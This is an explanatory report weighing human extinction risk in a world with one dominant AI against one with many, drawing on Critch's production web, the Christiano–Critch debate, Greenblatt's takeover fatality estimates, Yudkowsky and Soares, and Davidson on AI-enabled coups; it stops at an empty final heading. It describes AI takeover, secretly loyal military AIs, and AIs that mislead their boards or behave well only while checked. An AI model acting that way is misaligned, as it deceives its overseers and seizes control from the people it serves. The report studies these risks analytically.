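# One Dominant AI or Many: How the Extinction Risk Depends on Whom the AIs Serve

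## What is being compared, and whom an AI can serve

Human extinction from artificial intelligence is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, or people using them, cause the death of every human being. Researchers discuss it mostly in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at planning, research, persuasion and most other mental work, because such systems could take over the activities that now give people control of the planet. Writers disagree about whether people would be more likely to survive in a world dominated by a single AI or in one shared by many competing AIs.

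Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the AIs are obedient, so the opposing views can both be true. Someone who imagines obedient AIs may see danger in having many of them, since they would serve rival owners and make the rivalry faster and more destructive. Someone who imagines disobedient AIs may think that having many is safer, since several might restrain one another, while a single one would meet no opposition.

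Both pictures appear in the literature, often without being stated. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of premises, records both the argument that distributed narrow systems are safer than one concentrated superintelligence and the argument that open source and competition keep AIs near parity. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes AIs that do as their owners intend, but still warns that a sociopath could get hold of one and create a permanent dystopia. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* considers catastrophe more likely on the route to a single dominant power than on the route to a divided world, because developers would cut corners on safety and the winner might misuse the power. Adding rivals need not affect these two dangers in the same way, since cutting corners produces an AI that obeys nobody, while misuse requires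 one that obeys somebody.

### One power or several

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from the study of relations between states. The wiki of the EA Forum (2021), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the usual definitions. A system is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two, or more than two centers of power, though some writers call anything that is not unipolar "multipolar". The looser sense suits AI better, because two powers can fight or bargain just as five can. In a unipolar world, one AI, or one set of AIs working to the same end, holds power that no rival can check. In a multipolar world, several AIs, or several states or companies equipped with AIs, have different ends and none can overrule all the others. This test for unipolarity is strict enough that the world was multipolar even after the Cold War, because the United States, though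 it had no equal, could not have defied the rest of the world acting together.

Counting AIs is harder than counting states, because software can copy itself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works alongside a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI visits, because something in the swarm has connected the house to a defense contractor's network. It is unclear whether one AI did this, or eighteen, or some other number. To address legal liability, Arbel and colleagues propose two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each action of an AI to the human behind it. "Thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals,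 whatever model or hardware they run on.

Goals matter most for the risk of extinction, so this report counts AIs as one if they work toward the same goal and as many if they work toward different goals. A million copies carrying out a single plan count as one AI. A single company's product counts as two AIs when two governments at war with each other use it.

Everyday speech does not follow this rule. "An AI" may mean a single conversation, a trained model with all its conversations, a family of successive models, or all current AIs together. *The Pando Problem* compares this ambiguity to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system, which a botanist can count as one organism or as 47,000 trees. The choice matters to anyone who hopes to keep AIs in check by setting them against each other, because game theory gives different answers depending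 on who the players are. The essay suggests trying to make one hand fence in earnest against the other with toothpicks, which is very hard because one brain controls both. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and count two agents as one. According to *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a model that is trained one way for writing code and another for criticizing it may be easier to understand as two agents, provided it can tell the two situations apart.

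We can't tell an AI's goals from how it is sold or deployed, so we will sometimes be unsure how many separate powers there are. Copies of one model might serve rival customers for years while sharing a goal that none of the customers knows about. *The Pando Problem* raises the further possibility that AIs with similar training could act together without communicating, because each treats its own expectations as evidence of what the others will do. By the rule above, such AIs count as one power once they work toward a common goal.

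The number of builders, meaning the projects that develop advanced AI, can differ from the number of powers. A world with two builders can end up with one power. In the simplest model in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The polarity problem*, this happens whenever the first AI can prepare and carry out an attack before the second has caught up and prepared a defense. There can also be many powers with only one builder, if it sells to customers with conflicting aims. Rivals can also merge. Two states might jointly build an AI whose first duty is to enforce their treaty, and if that AI became strong enough to overrule both of them, the world would have become unipolar by agreement.

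### Principals and alignment

A principal is the person, company, state or other body on whose behalf an AI acts. An AI is aligned with a principal if it tries to do what that principal wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defines an aligned AI in nearly the same way, as one that tries to do what its "designers/users" want, but designers and users can want opposite things. A chatbot that secretly passes its user's business plans to the company that made it is aligned with the company but not with the user. Calling an AI "aligned" is therefore not very informative unless we specify the principal. It is also not praise, since an AI that faithfully helps a warlord is aligned with the warlord.

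A misaligned AI pursues goals that no human principal wants it to pursue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly describes the danger of poorly aligned values as goals "that no human being desires". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the same distinction in its instructions for preparing test questions about misaligned behavior, which exclude cases where an AI shares the values of its humans and those humans are evil. The distinction matters for extinction risk because even an evil human needs food and air, while an AI that serves no human may need neither.

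Real systems could fall in between. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report on the case for worrying about misaligned AI, allows that training could remove an AI's tendency to harm people directly but leave it prone to seek power in ways nobody intended. Such an AI would be misaligned, but it would pose a different risk to people than a misaligned AI without that restraint.

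### Serving a user and serving society

Even if every AI obeys its user, the result may still be bad for the users as a group, just as drivers who each have full control of their cars can end up in a traffic jam. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a 2020 post, Andrew Critch defined alignment as getting an AI to do, or try to do, what "a human person or institution" wants, and argued that progress on alignment in this sense is not enough to keep humanity safe. He sorted research fields by how many humans and how many AIs they deal with. Alignment research usually deals with the "single/single" case of one person and one AI, but these AIs will operate in a "multi/multi" world, with many people, many AIs and many conflicts of interest.

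Critch also calculated how sure one must be that each AI-related operation is safe if people carry out a million of them and any one could end in extinction. To be just 55 percent sure that all of them go safely, one has to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each (0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is roughly 0.55). This calculation treats the operations as independent, which they may not be. Harms that add up, such as pollution or the exhaustion of a resource, can become intolerable over a million operations even if none goes wrong and each does only a tolerable amount of harm.

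The *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which condenses a longer report by Critch and David Krueger, warns that solving single/single problems could speed up the deployment of powerful AI and so bring about the multi/multi world before anyone is ready for it. According to *Triple Risk*, systems that do not prioritize accumulating power are also likely to lose influence to those that do, which may threaten catastrophe even when the systems are aligned.

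A commenter on Critch's post turned his distinction into a ranking of three outcomes. In the best, the AIs, taken together, serve society as a whole. In the second, engineers can align an AI with its user but nobody has managed to align all the AIs with everyone, so a minority takes absolute power and abuses it, or factions go to war. In the worst, the AIs obey no one and the future contains almost nothing that people value. The commenter granted that some versions of the second outcome could be worse than the third. The ranking is based on how good the future is, not on how many people survive, so the second outcome includes both a minority with absolute power that might keep everyone alive and a war between factions that might kill everyone.

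Another reader asked why firms and governments could not use aligned AIs to represent their shareholders and citizens, in which case aligning AIs with their users would do much to align them with society. Critch replied that making every individual's agent stronger does not by itself make a society better able to survive, and might speed it toward a destructive outcome. They disagree about whether better tools would let institutions keep pace with the problems those tools create.

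### Extinction, disempowerment and tyranny

Extinction means that no humans are left alive, for example because the AIs' factories heat the planet until the last person dies. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. This would include a world where AIs run the companies, courts and armies while people live on, well fed but without influence, in places the AIs have no use for. Tyranny means that some humans use AIs to rule the rest. A dictator who commands a police force of AIs that never disobeys him is a tyrant, and a human is still in charge. Writers often conflate these outcomes. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* presents an argument for "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction", but extinction is only one form of disempowerment, so a reader who takes it to be the conclusion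 will infer more than the argument shows.

Carlsmith's report is about disempowerment, a permanent loss of human power that people might survive. He put the chance of this kind of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 raised the figure to more than 10 percent. He did not think it would take a single dominant AI. The key risk, he wrote, is that nearly all humans lose power for good, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compared humans to chimpanzees, which are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world. The comparison fits disempowerment better than extinction, because chimpanzees still exist. He thought that if nearly all of the most capable AIs were seeking power in unintended ways, and were also driving most scientific and economic growth, the human position would be tenuous however those AIs divided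 power among themselves.

AI could also cause side-effect extinction, in which its activity destroys what humans need to live without anyone intending their deaths. Carlsmith lists food, water, air, energy and a habitable climate as the things at stake, and notes that "sufficient indifference" to them could have the same effect as an attack. The Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* discusses the claim that existential risk is most likely to come through externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction.

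Machines need land, materials, power and cooling, but they don't need the narrow range of conditions that human bodies do. Factories and solar panels can take over farmland, and an economy whose producers are machines doesn't need wheat to feed them. Chip plants and cooling systems use fresh water. Oxygen would probably run short last, because burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up at most a few percent of the oxygen in the air. A dangerous shortage would require industry on a far larger scale or deliberate removal, which a machine owner might want in order to prevent rust.

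Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the Earth radiates into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of temperature. The planet absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and human industry uses about 20 terawatts. Raising the temperature at which the Earth radiates by ten degrees Celsius, from 255 to 265 kelvin, would take about 17 percent more power, or roughly 20,000 terawatts from sources other than the sunlight already arriving. That is a thousand times present use, or ten doublings. This rough estimate ignores changes in clouds, ice and water vapor, which would shift the figure. Ten degrees of warming would make much of the tropics deadly and would probably wreck most harvests, but it might not cause extinction, because small groups might survive in cold regions or sealed shelters.

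### The five cases

Aristotle classified governments by whether one person, a few or many hold power, and whether they govern for the common good or for themselves. This gives six forms, from monarchy and tyranny to polity and mob rule. Inoue applies this scheme to AI in a February 2026 workshop paper, *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*. Inoue treats a single dominant AI as the rule of one, competing states or companies that own superintelligence as the rule of a few, and an interdependent "ecosystem" of AIs, people and companies as the rule of many.

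The number of rulers carries over well to the question of extinction, but the split between common good and private benefit carries over less well. Inoue links successful alignment of a single AI with a philosopher-king who considers the welfare of all humanity, though an AI aligned in Critch's sense may serve just one person. Inoue labels failed alignment "Tyranny, X-Risk" (existential risk), which puts oppression and death in the same category. For extinction, it is more useful to ask which humans, if any, the AIs serve.

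| Case | Powers | Whom the AIs serve | What people's survival depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned AI | One | One principal: a person, a company, a state or humanity as a whole | What the principal orders, and how well the principal foresees the results |
| One misaligned AI | One | No human | Whether its goal leaves people what they need to live |
| Many AIs serving rival principals | Several | Humans or human bodies with conflicting aims | Whether the principals can limit their competition and avoid war |
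| Many misaligned AIs | Several | No human | Whether any powerful AI gains from keeping people alive, and what the AIs do to the Earth and to each other |
| Mixed | Several | Human principals in some cases, no human in others | How much power the aligned AIs hold, and how they use it |

Under the counting rule, a thousand AIs count as one aligned AI if they all obey one general, or as one misaligned AI if they are misaligned and share a goal. Critch's later story of a "production web" of automated companies belongs with the cases of rival principals.

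In the mixed case, much depends on the critical share, the smallest fraction of AIs, weighted by power, that must be aligned for humans to survive. Weighting matters because a hundred aligned household assistants may count for less than one misaligned system that runs a power grid. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss a population in which one AI in ten is aligned, but they assumed that fraction rather than measuring it. It is also unclear how often a mixture would arise. Carlsmith points out that the safety of different AIs can be correlated even when their builders do not coordinate. If many builders share a training method, data or design with the same hidden flaw, their AIs may all turn out misaligned, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Even with dozens of builders, there would then be no aligned AIs to counter the others.

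## One dominant AI, obedient or not

A dominant AI has no equal to fight or hold it back, so whether people survive depends mostly on what that AI is trying to do. This makes a world with one dominant AI a useful baseline for worlds with several. Suppose such an AI already holds power, leaving aside any fighting that brought it there, which could itself be deadly.

### Why a misaligned AI might kill everyone

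Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case that it would in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect the danger to come from the AI's goals going wrong rather than from hatred, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains how that would happen. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its outputs are good, which shapes how it behaves in training but leaves its goals unknown. Evolution shaped humans in a similarly indirect way. Ancestors who liked sweet food got more energy and were more likely to survive, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Training that rewards an AI for winning people's approval could likewise give it a goal that has little to do with their welfare.

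Strange goals would matter less if the AI still needed people, and at first it might. Luisa Rodriguez's write-up of an interview about robot economies describes a possible stage in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over the phone. But once robots could build and repair other robots, the AI would no longer need the workers, and a strike would not hurt it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". The AI also wouldn't need anyone's consent, because nobody could overrule it.

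An AI that neither needed people nor cared about them might cause their extinction as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares compare our position to that of orangutans, which lose their forests to people who want the land but bear them no ill will. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, also from the supplement, they suggest that the AI might use the oceans to cool its computers, turn the Earth's matter into space probes, and surround the Sun with solar collectors that leave the planet dark. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would take some engineering, because the gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit, while collectors closer to the Sun naturally travel faster. Heat from the collectors could also cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Modest goals would not necessarily make the AI safer. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point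 where it just leaves us alone?* points out that an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would still start on Earth and might use up the planet on its way to them.

People would die long before an AI boiled the oceans. Boiling them away takes about 4 × 10²⁷ joules. At 20,000 terawatts, enough to warm the planet by ten degrees, that would take about 6,000 years, even if no heat escaped into space. To finish in a century, the AI would need about sixty times as much power, and the surface would become unlivable well before its industry reached that size. People in sealed shelters would survive only if the AI built the shelters or at least left them alone.

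The AI might also kill people deliberately, to get rid of a threat. People could launch missiles, sabotage its power supply or build a second AI with different goals. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post, asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" This motive is strongest while the AI's hold on power is insecure, whereas its use of resources becomes more dangerous later, as its industry grows. That resource use could also give the AI a motive to kill that it previously lacked, because people who noticed the seas heating up would presumably fight back.

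### Why it might leave many people alive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that humanity would have about a 25 percent chance of going extinct if misaligned AIs took over. Averaging over the possible outcomes, he expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

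Greenblatt starts from how little an AI would give up by sparing us. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own figures, the Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive, in shelters if necessary, would very likely delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach because of the delay. So an AI that cared about people only very slightly might still be willing to keep them alive.

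The AI might want to spare people because training left it with some concern for them, or because other parties, such as aliens it expects to meet, might reward it for doing so. Greenblatt counts "acausal" trade among these rewards. In such a trade, two parties that cannot communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people at about 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive is not enough at about 20 percent. It might not be enough if, for example, the AI is impatient or never gets around to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organizations. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15 percent chance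 that industrial expansion causes extinction. Most of the remaining 10 points come from AIs that actively want people dead (about 4 percent) and from takeovers in which killing everyone is useful (about 5 percent).

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people don't do things merely because they take little effort. You could easily keep forty-one stones in your house, but you don't. The AI would keep us alive only if it preferred doing so to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. Friendly behavior today doesn't show that it would. According to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time may do so for many reasons that would not lead it to set aside anything for people later.

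A commenter on the forum version of Greenblatt's notes made a similar objection using fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1 percent of it on apples. An AI could likewise be slightly fond of people and still use every galaxy for something it liked more. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a billionth of what one has, however much that is. Even people with fairly utilitarian views, he wrote, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* gives the example of cows. People kill cows when it serves some purpose, but they also care a little about what cows want and don't kill them for trivial reasons.

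Much therefore depends on whether training tends to produce this kind of restraint. Humans have it to some degree, but they evolved among others whose cooperation they needed. Nobody has observed how a system far more capable than people treats them once it no longer needs them.

Greenblatt and his readers also disagreed about whether an AI would kill many people to take power. He pointed out that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. Mass killing provokes resistance, so an AI that could gain control gradually would have reason to avoid it. Critics replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and may fear sanctions from trading partners, while an AI would have neither concern. This weakens the comparison with coups, but an AI that was not yet secure would still have to worry about provoking resistance. Another commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear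 war and then rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. If so, the AI would have to hunt down or starve the survivors to cause extinction.

During this discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25 to about 35 percent. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25 percent. If the second figure also covers only industrial expansion, adding the other causes brings the total risk of such an outcome to about a third. He does not count people as dead if an AI scans their brains and runs them as software with their consent, so the risk would be higher if only people with living human bodies counted as survivors.

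These estimates cover takeovers by several AIs as well as by one, and some of his reasons for pessimism apply only to several. AIs in an industrial race might be unable to spare the resources to shelter people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from a pandemic. On his reasoning, a single dominant AI should be somewhat less likely to kill everyone than his overall estimate implies. One of his critics, who thought extinction much more likely, also found survival most plausible with a single AI, provided it became so powerful so quickly that it had nothing to fear from people.

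### What obedience prevents

If the dominant AI is aligned with a human principal, some of these dangers disappear. There is no other AI to fight and no competitor to race. A firm that slows down to protect a river may lose business to one that doesn't, but a sole ruler can shut down a polluting factory without falling behind anyone. The AI would also no longer be indifferent to the conditions that human bodies need, because its principal needs them.

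The principal could still order everyone's death, or accept it as a consequence of pursuing something else. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a forum essay about rule by one person with an obedient superintelligence, lists "an empty universe for solitude" among the strange things such a ruler might want. The essay considers this unlikely, because the ruler could make everyone richer than kings while giving up almost nothing. This is Greenblatt's argument again about how little it would take to spare people, but it is stronger here because we know that most humans care at least a little about strangers, and we don't know this about AIs.

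People could also die by mistake. The essay attributes far more deaths under dictators to incompetence and bad information than to malice. In the Soviet Union, for example, a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. An honest and extremely capable adviser would prevent most such blunders, but it could still make its own mistakes, and the ruler could ignore its advice.

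In a world with one dominant AI, both the AI and its principal are single points of failure, meaning that the failure of either brings down the whole system. If the AI released a microbe to break down plastic waste and the microbe turned out to destroy crops, there would be no independent power with its own laboratories and seed stocks to repair the damage. Small risks also add up if the arrangement lasts. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error each year, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving for a thousand years. Rivals would not necessarily improve these odds, because they could correct only errors that leave enough time to do so, and each could make fatal errors of its own.

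Finally, the AI's goals might drift as it learns or designs its successors. It would already control the factories and weapons, so people would end up under a misaligned dominant AI without any takeover. A ruler who had seized power by force might be especially vulnerable to this. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AIs to stage a coup has to trust them and can't easily use other people to keep them under control, which would make it easy for misaligned AIs to take power.

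### Whose survival protects everyone else

If the principal is human, extinction includes the principal's death. An obedient AI could therefore cause extinction only by killing the person or people it serves, or by leaving so few survivors that they later die out. How much this protects everyone else depends on who the principal is.

Protection against extinction is strongest if the AI serves humanity as a whole, because extinction would then require a mistake or a collective decision to die out. But the AI needs some procedure, such as a vote or a council, to learn what humanity wants, and whoever controls that procedure may become the AI's real principal.

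A state that protects its own citizens prevents human extinction, even if it treats everyone else terribly. It could vaccinate its population and then release a disease that killed billions of foreigners, and humanity would still survive. Foreigners would be safer from climate damage, because a state cannot keep the air and oceans habitable for its own citizens alone. But a government with robot soldiers and workers no longer needs its citizens' labor or taxes. If the AI obeys only the leaders, the citizens' survival depends on what the leaders want.

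A company may offer the least protection, because it can exist on paper without any living people. An AI that tries to maximize a company's assets could keep doing so after the last shareholder died. In practice the AI might obey the chief executive instead, making one person its real principal. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the team's guesses of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AIs themselves do not take over. The guesses range from 2 to 20 percent, and would be higher if they included small groups.

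If a dominant AI obeys one ruler, keeping that ruler alive protects almost nobody else, because the ruler could live in a sealed habitat with a farm and a clinic. If everyone else died, humanity would go extinct when the ruler died. Other people would survive only if the ruler wanted them to, and after the ruler's death their survival would depend on what the AI did next. If the AI kept following the dead ruler's instructions, it would no longer serve a living person whose bodily needs limited what it did to the planet.

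### Taking power with an obedient AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, has studied how a person or small group could reach this position. According to a forum summary, his report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, *AI-enabled coups*, starts from the fact that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants. In the interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where dissatisfaction with a military government became so widespread that the soldiers eventually returned power to a more democratic one. With sufficiently capable AI, the rulers could have replaced the people who refused to cooperate.

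AI could also make it easier to seize power in the first place. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that military coups succeed when soldiers believe that everyone else already supports the coup. This is why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have won. Davidson thinks one person could carry out a coup if 10 percent of a country's military AIs were secretly loyal to that person and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

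All of this could produce a tyranny without causing extinction. 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, calls the result "the political disempowerment of almost all humans". But the ruler would no longer need those people's work or consent, so they would lose the same protection they would lose under a misaligned AI.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, because developers reward AIs for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty. The people most willing to seize power are also more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. He acknowledges that an AI takeover would be a sign that the AI's training had gone badly wrong, but he thinks the training might have failed mainly to make the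 AI obedient, and that the AI might still have fairly good values. He is less confident about future AIs, whose training may reward getting things done much more than being kind. A commenter on the forum version recalls that several earlier discussions concluded the opposite, that a human takeover would probably be better on average.

Davidson compares how bad rule by humans and rule by an AI would be overall, but the ranking could easily be reversed for extinction risk alone. He treats sadism and revenge as reasons to fear human rulers, but a sadistic ruler would need to keep some victims alive. He also notes that some humans may not care about extinction as such, though such a ruler might still want company or admiration. An AI with alien goals would have no desire to torture people, and it might also have no reason to preserve what they need to live. Someone could consistently prefer rule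 by the AI for Davidson's reasons and still think it more likely to kill everyone.

### How much alignment changes the risk

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* predicts that if one of the people most likely to gain control of a superintelligence did so, there would be a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1 to 10 percent chance of a truly horrible one. The author bases these figures on psychology and calls the uncertainty large, since no ruler in history has been as secure as this person would be. The bad outcomes in the essay mostly involve cruelty or stagnation, so the chance of extinction should be lower than 10 percent. But even if every bad outcome meant extinction, the risk would be well below Greenblatt's 25 percent for misaligned AIs. The difference would be much greater on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because they expect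 a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone almost regardless of the details.

Whether a dominant AI is obedient may affect the extinction risk more than whether there is one AI or many. If one obedient AI carried a 5 percent risk of extinction and one misaligned AI a 25 percent risk, the number of AIs would matter as much as their alignment only if many obedient AIs also carried a risk of about 25 percent. Their owners' wars and rivalries would have to kill everyone in about one such world out of four. If a single misaligned AI were almost certain to kill everyone, adding more misaligned AIs could hardly raise the risk, though it might lower it if they restrained one another.

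## Many AIs serving rival humans: economic competition

People who own obedient AIs still need air, water and food, so none of them would order an AI to destroy these things. But together they could ruin the Earth if each gained from producing a little more and suffered only a small part of the damage. The best-known version of this worry is a story Critch published in 2021.

### The production web

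Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with a scenario in which researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and several companies turn it into "management assistants". These read a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct staff and even settle disputes without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.

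The most automated firms can close deals fastest, and they start to trade mainly with each other. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with robot factories that can build almost anything, form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One firm develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The firms also stop using banks, which are too slow, and pay each other in digital currencies, so regulators lose the records that would have shown what the firms were doing.

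At first people have little to complain about, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them happy. By the time everyone is sure something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, none of which is critical to machines, until no humans are left.

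Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from firms, but countries with looser rules attract more firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. By then, shutting down the web would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the fastest version, trading programs give away houses and food within a year or so, then start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more a day.

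Critch calls this kind of competition a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it leads to the same result no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if different people take the lead or someone wanders off and catches up later. Shutting down one reckless company might therefore achieve little, because a competitor would take over its customers. Critch also thinks that self-copying factories are more likely with many powers than with one, because competition favors whoever produces fastest.

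### Whether an obedient firm ever harms its owners

The main objections appear in the comments under Critch's post. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, read the story as ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants don't pursue their own users' goals. The story partly supports this reading, since Critch writes that the firms' "true objectives" are opaque networks of parameters, which training has tuned for productive business practices. If the firms' AIs pursue production for its own sake, they serve no human, and the story isn't about rival owners. Kosoy also raised the possibility that AIs could obey different users but together produce a result that is bad for all those users. Critch answered that he meant this second possibility.

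Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked Critch at which decision an obedient firm starts to harm its shareholders. Such a firm would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. But its shareholders would still own the proceeds and could spend them on whatever they needed. If food or oxygen ran short, an obedient AI should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano also wondered why the AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. People already trade under competitive pressure, and he thought most of what they make ends up as things people want. He saw no reason for this to change when obedient AIs did the trading.

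Another commenter doubted that firms serve their shareholders even now. Companies try to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting the people who hold them. Shares in a water company might rise during a drought that ruins a shareholder's farm. An AI whose goal was to raise the share price would be loyal to the company but not to any human.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

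In his reply to Christiano, Critch argued that alignment is a matter of degree, not something an AI either has or lacks. An AI can fall slightly short of what its owner wants, and these small shortfalls add up over a million decisions.

He also expected owners to give up some alignment knowingly. At first, the AI chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects it when its decisions drift from what the members want. These meetings slow the company down while its rivals speed up, so the board tells the AI to act without checking in. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but they never agree to do so together. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. In his view, the boards' failure to bargain with each other leaves their own AIs less aligned with them.

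Christiano thought this AI was more than slightly misaligned. In his view, an AI is a textbook case of misalignment if it keeps its board content from day to day while moving ever further from what the board really wants, or if it behaves well only while someone can check on it.

A third participant suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, an AI that skips it may start out only slightly wrong. But if a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was never close to what the board wanted. Christiano may expect the checks to become much harder as AIs become more capable, while Critch may expect them to stay easy but become too slow for the market.

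But skipped board meetings can't fully explain how everyone dies. An AI that was trying to do what the board members wanted would warn them that the company's plans would kill them, since sending a message takes only a moment and doesn't require a meeting. So either the AI keeps quiet, in which case it is badly misaligned, or it warns the board and the board doesn't act. A board with an obedient AI would fail to act on such a warning only if it didn't believe it, didn't care, or couldn't solve the problem alone.

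### How much ground a cautious owner loses

Critch gave an example in which the people in charge stop caring about human survival. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that puts efficiency first, but the change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. A becomes more productive, and B lets a similar group grow to keep up. Eventually, people who care little about human survival run both cultures, and throughout, the AIs have obeyed whoever was in charge.

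Christiano questioned whether the efficient group would win, because people who care about human welfare can invest too and need to spend only a little of their income on staying safe and comfortable. He imagined an economy in which the average owner saves 99 percent of income and one owner saves only 95 percent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, the lower saver's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

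The exact figure depends on how saving turns into growth. Suppose that all owners earn the same return, and that the growth rate of their wealth is proportional to the fraction of income they save. If the economy grows by a factor G while owners save a fraction S on average, the wealth of someone who saves a fraction s grows by a factor G^(s/S). That person's share of the economy therefore changes by the factor

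G^(s/S) / G = G^(s/S − 1).

For G = 10,000, s = 0.95 and S = 0.99, the exponent is about −0.04 and the factor is about 0.69. The owner loses a little under a third of the original share, which is less than Christiano said. To lose half, the owner would have to save only about 91.5 percent of income. Both figures support his argument. An owner who saves 95 percent spends five times as large a fraction of income as the average owner, but loses share slowly and ends up about 6,900 times richer.

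Growing richer doesn't help much with buying things whose supply is fixed. If farmland became 10,000 times more expensive, the owner who saved 95 percent could still afford 69 percent as much as before. An owner who saved half would be about 105 times richer but could afford only about 1 percent as much. Someone who had lived on wages and saved nothing couldn't buy any once the wages stopped.

The calculation also assumes that owners keep their property. Christiano noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this effect does, and that seizures in war move much more still. He thought competition was most likely to do harm through insecure property, a race to claim space, or war between blocs that save more and blocs that save less. The calculation leaves out anything that owners can't buy separately, such as a livable climate, which even an owner who is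 6,900 times richer has to share with everyone else.

Critch answered that people in culture B who want more influence would often find it easiest to invest in A's efficient firms or copy them, making such firms even more common. He also thought that firms with one simple aim might cooperate better than people with many different values. Christiano doubted this, because firms that cooperated in the way Critch had in mind would lose out to competitors. For example, a US manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would lose out to a US manufacturer that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms that obeyed their shareholders could make the same deal, so it wouldn't give an advantage to firms that ignored their shareholders.

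### The atmosphere as a commons

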